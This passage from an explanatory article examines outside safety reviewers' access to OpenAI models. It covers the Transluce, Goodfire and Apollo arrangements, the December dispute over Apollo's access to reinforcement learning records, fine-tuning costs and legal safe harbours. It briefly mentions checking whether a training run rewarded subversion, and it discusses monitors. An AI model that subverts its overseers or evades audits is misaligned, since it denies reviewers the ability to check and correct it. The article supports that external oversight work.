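Transluce, a non-profit, explains its terms in the most detail. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models, at least one of them for internal use only. Transluce can run some of its own tools and tests on these models. OpenAI decides on any request for more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined. If Transluce asks to fine-tune a model, its report should therefore show whether OpenAI agreed. Transluce plans a further assessment with broader access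 in early 2027.

Under its agreement, Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. If it got permission to fine-tune one and found a dangerous ability, it could report this to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the unredacted findings, but could not tell the public.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Its access seems to go beyond any that Charnock and colleagues knew of in January, at least for reading a model's internals. But its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and it aims to help them fix problems as well as find them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The arrangement is therefore weaker evidence of independent access than the other three agreements.

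### Does this amount to employee-level access?

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Other critics say the same of the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that the reviewers have narrow assignments and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She told NPR that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio). Apollo can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance.

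Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired, had been its technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assignments includes checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, though he welcomes the programme and thinks the partners are credible.

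OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with reviewers over time. Reviewers can ask to speak to other employees and ask the company to confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurances, said the reviewers get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

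Reading training records and querying unreleased checkpoints is much more access than outside reviewers usually get. But the published terms don't give the reviewers the freedom an employee would have to follow up a surprising result without first negotiating for access.

### The December dispute over Apollo's access

The disagreement became public in early December. Alex Meinke of Apollo wrote on social media that OpenAI was not giving reviewers the access it had promised, and had interpreted the assessment as covering only one part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Chen said that reviewers had access to the company's largest training run so far, as well as transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions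 while talks were continuing.

The fullest account is Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch. It identifies reinforcement learning as the disputed part of training. Neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, and OpenAI has not said which part of Meinke's statement it considers wrong. Nothing in the account suggests that Apollo asked to fine-tune a model.

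The two statements can be partly reconciled. The company's largest training run could involve a great deal of material and still be only one stage in training one model. Chen's description also resembles the assignment OpenAI had announced for METR, whereas Apollo had announced a broader assessment of training, evaluations and internal use.

Records from a single reinforcement learning run could support a conclusion about whether that run rewarded subversion. They would show little about earlier or later training, or about how models behaved when staff used them. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale warned the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. That problem may disappear if Chen's offer to consider more access leads to a wider scope. Otherwise, Apollo's agreement at least lets it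 say publicly which questions it could not assess.

### Engineering costs and short visits

The computing cost of a small fine-tuning project is low. Suppose a reviewer trains on 500 examples of 2,000 tokens each, three times over, and the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token. By the rule $C \approx 6PD$, this takes

$$6 \times 10^{11} \times (3 \times 10^{6}) = 1.8 \times 10^{18}\ \text{FLOP}$$

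If a graphics processor performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, the job takes 75 minutes of processor time and costs $2.50 at $2 an hour. A model of this size would need many processors at once, which raises the cost somewhat, but computing is clearly not the obstacle. Repeating part of a frontier reinforcement learning run, as in the test of two graders above, could cost far more.

For a small project, most of the cost is staff time. Engineers have to build an interface that lets an outsider start training jobs without seeing other company secrets, and someone has to supervise its use. Charnock and colleagues note that companies may lack staff with the experience or time to set up such safeguards. They suggest shared standards, which would shorten negotiations, and a single liaison for each review. Secure enclaves are not yet efficient enough for large computations and currently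 require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

A company that already sells fine-tuning has built most of this interface. Google could presumably adapt its fine-tuning service for reviewers at little cost. OpenAI has less reason to maintain its service as customers leave, so reviewers may find it easier to get fine-tuning access to its models soon than in a few years.

Short visits can also prevent reviewers from using the access they have. According to Mother Jones, three outside researchers in the investigation after the Hugging Face attack had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. A reviewer who also had to design and repeat training runs would need far longer.

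### Terms of service and legal protection

Researchers who have no agreement with the developer also face legal risks. They may be able to fine-tune a model through a paid service, but deliberately training it to answer harmful requests could break the company's terms. The company might close their account before they finish, or sue them.

Some companies promise not to take legal action against people who look for security flaws in good faith, a protection called a safe harbour. The 2023 version of OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* treats such research as authorised under the main US law against computer misuse and exempt from the copyright law on bypassing technical controls. It also waives any terms of service that would interfere with the research.

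In return, researchers may test only the systems the policy covers and must report flaws promptly. They must keep the details confidential until OpenAI authorises their release, which it aims to do within 90 days. Anyone who comes across model weights must stop testing, delete the local copy and report the discovery immediately.

OpenAI's legal protection for vulnerability research more clearly covers someone who discovers a way to steal a model than someone who fine-tunes one to measure how dangerous it could become. The fine-tuning service may have worked as OpenAI intended, so it is unclear whether the result counts as a vulnerability. OpenAI also can't waive other people's claims or prevent a prosecutor from bringing charges. Researchers who plan a fine-tuning test would be safer with written permission that names the model, the kind of training data they may use and what they may publish.
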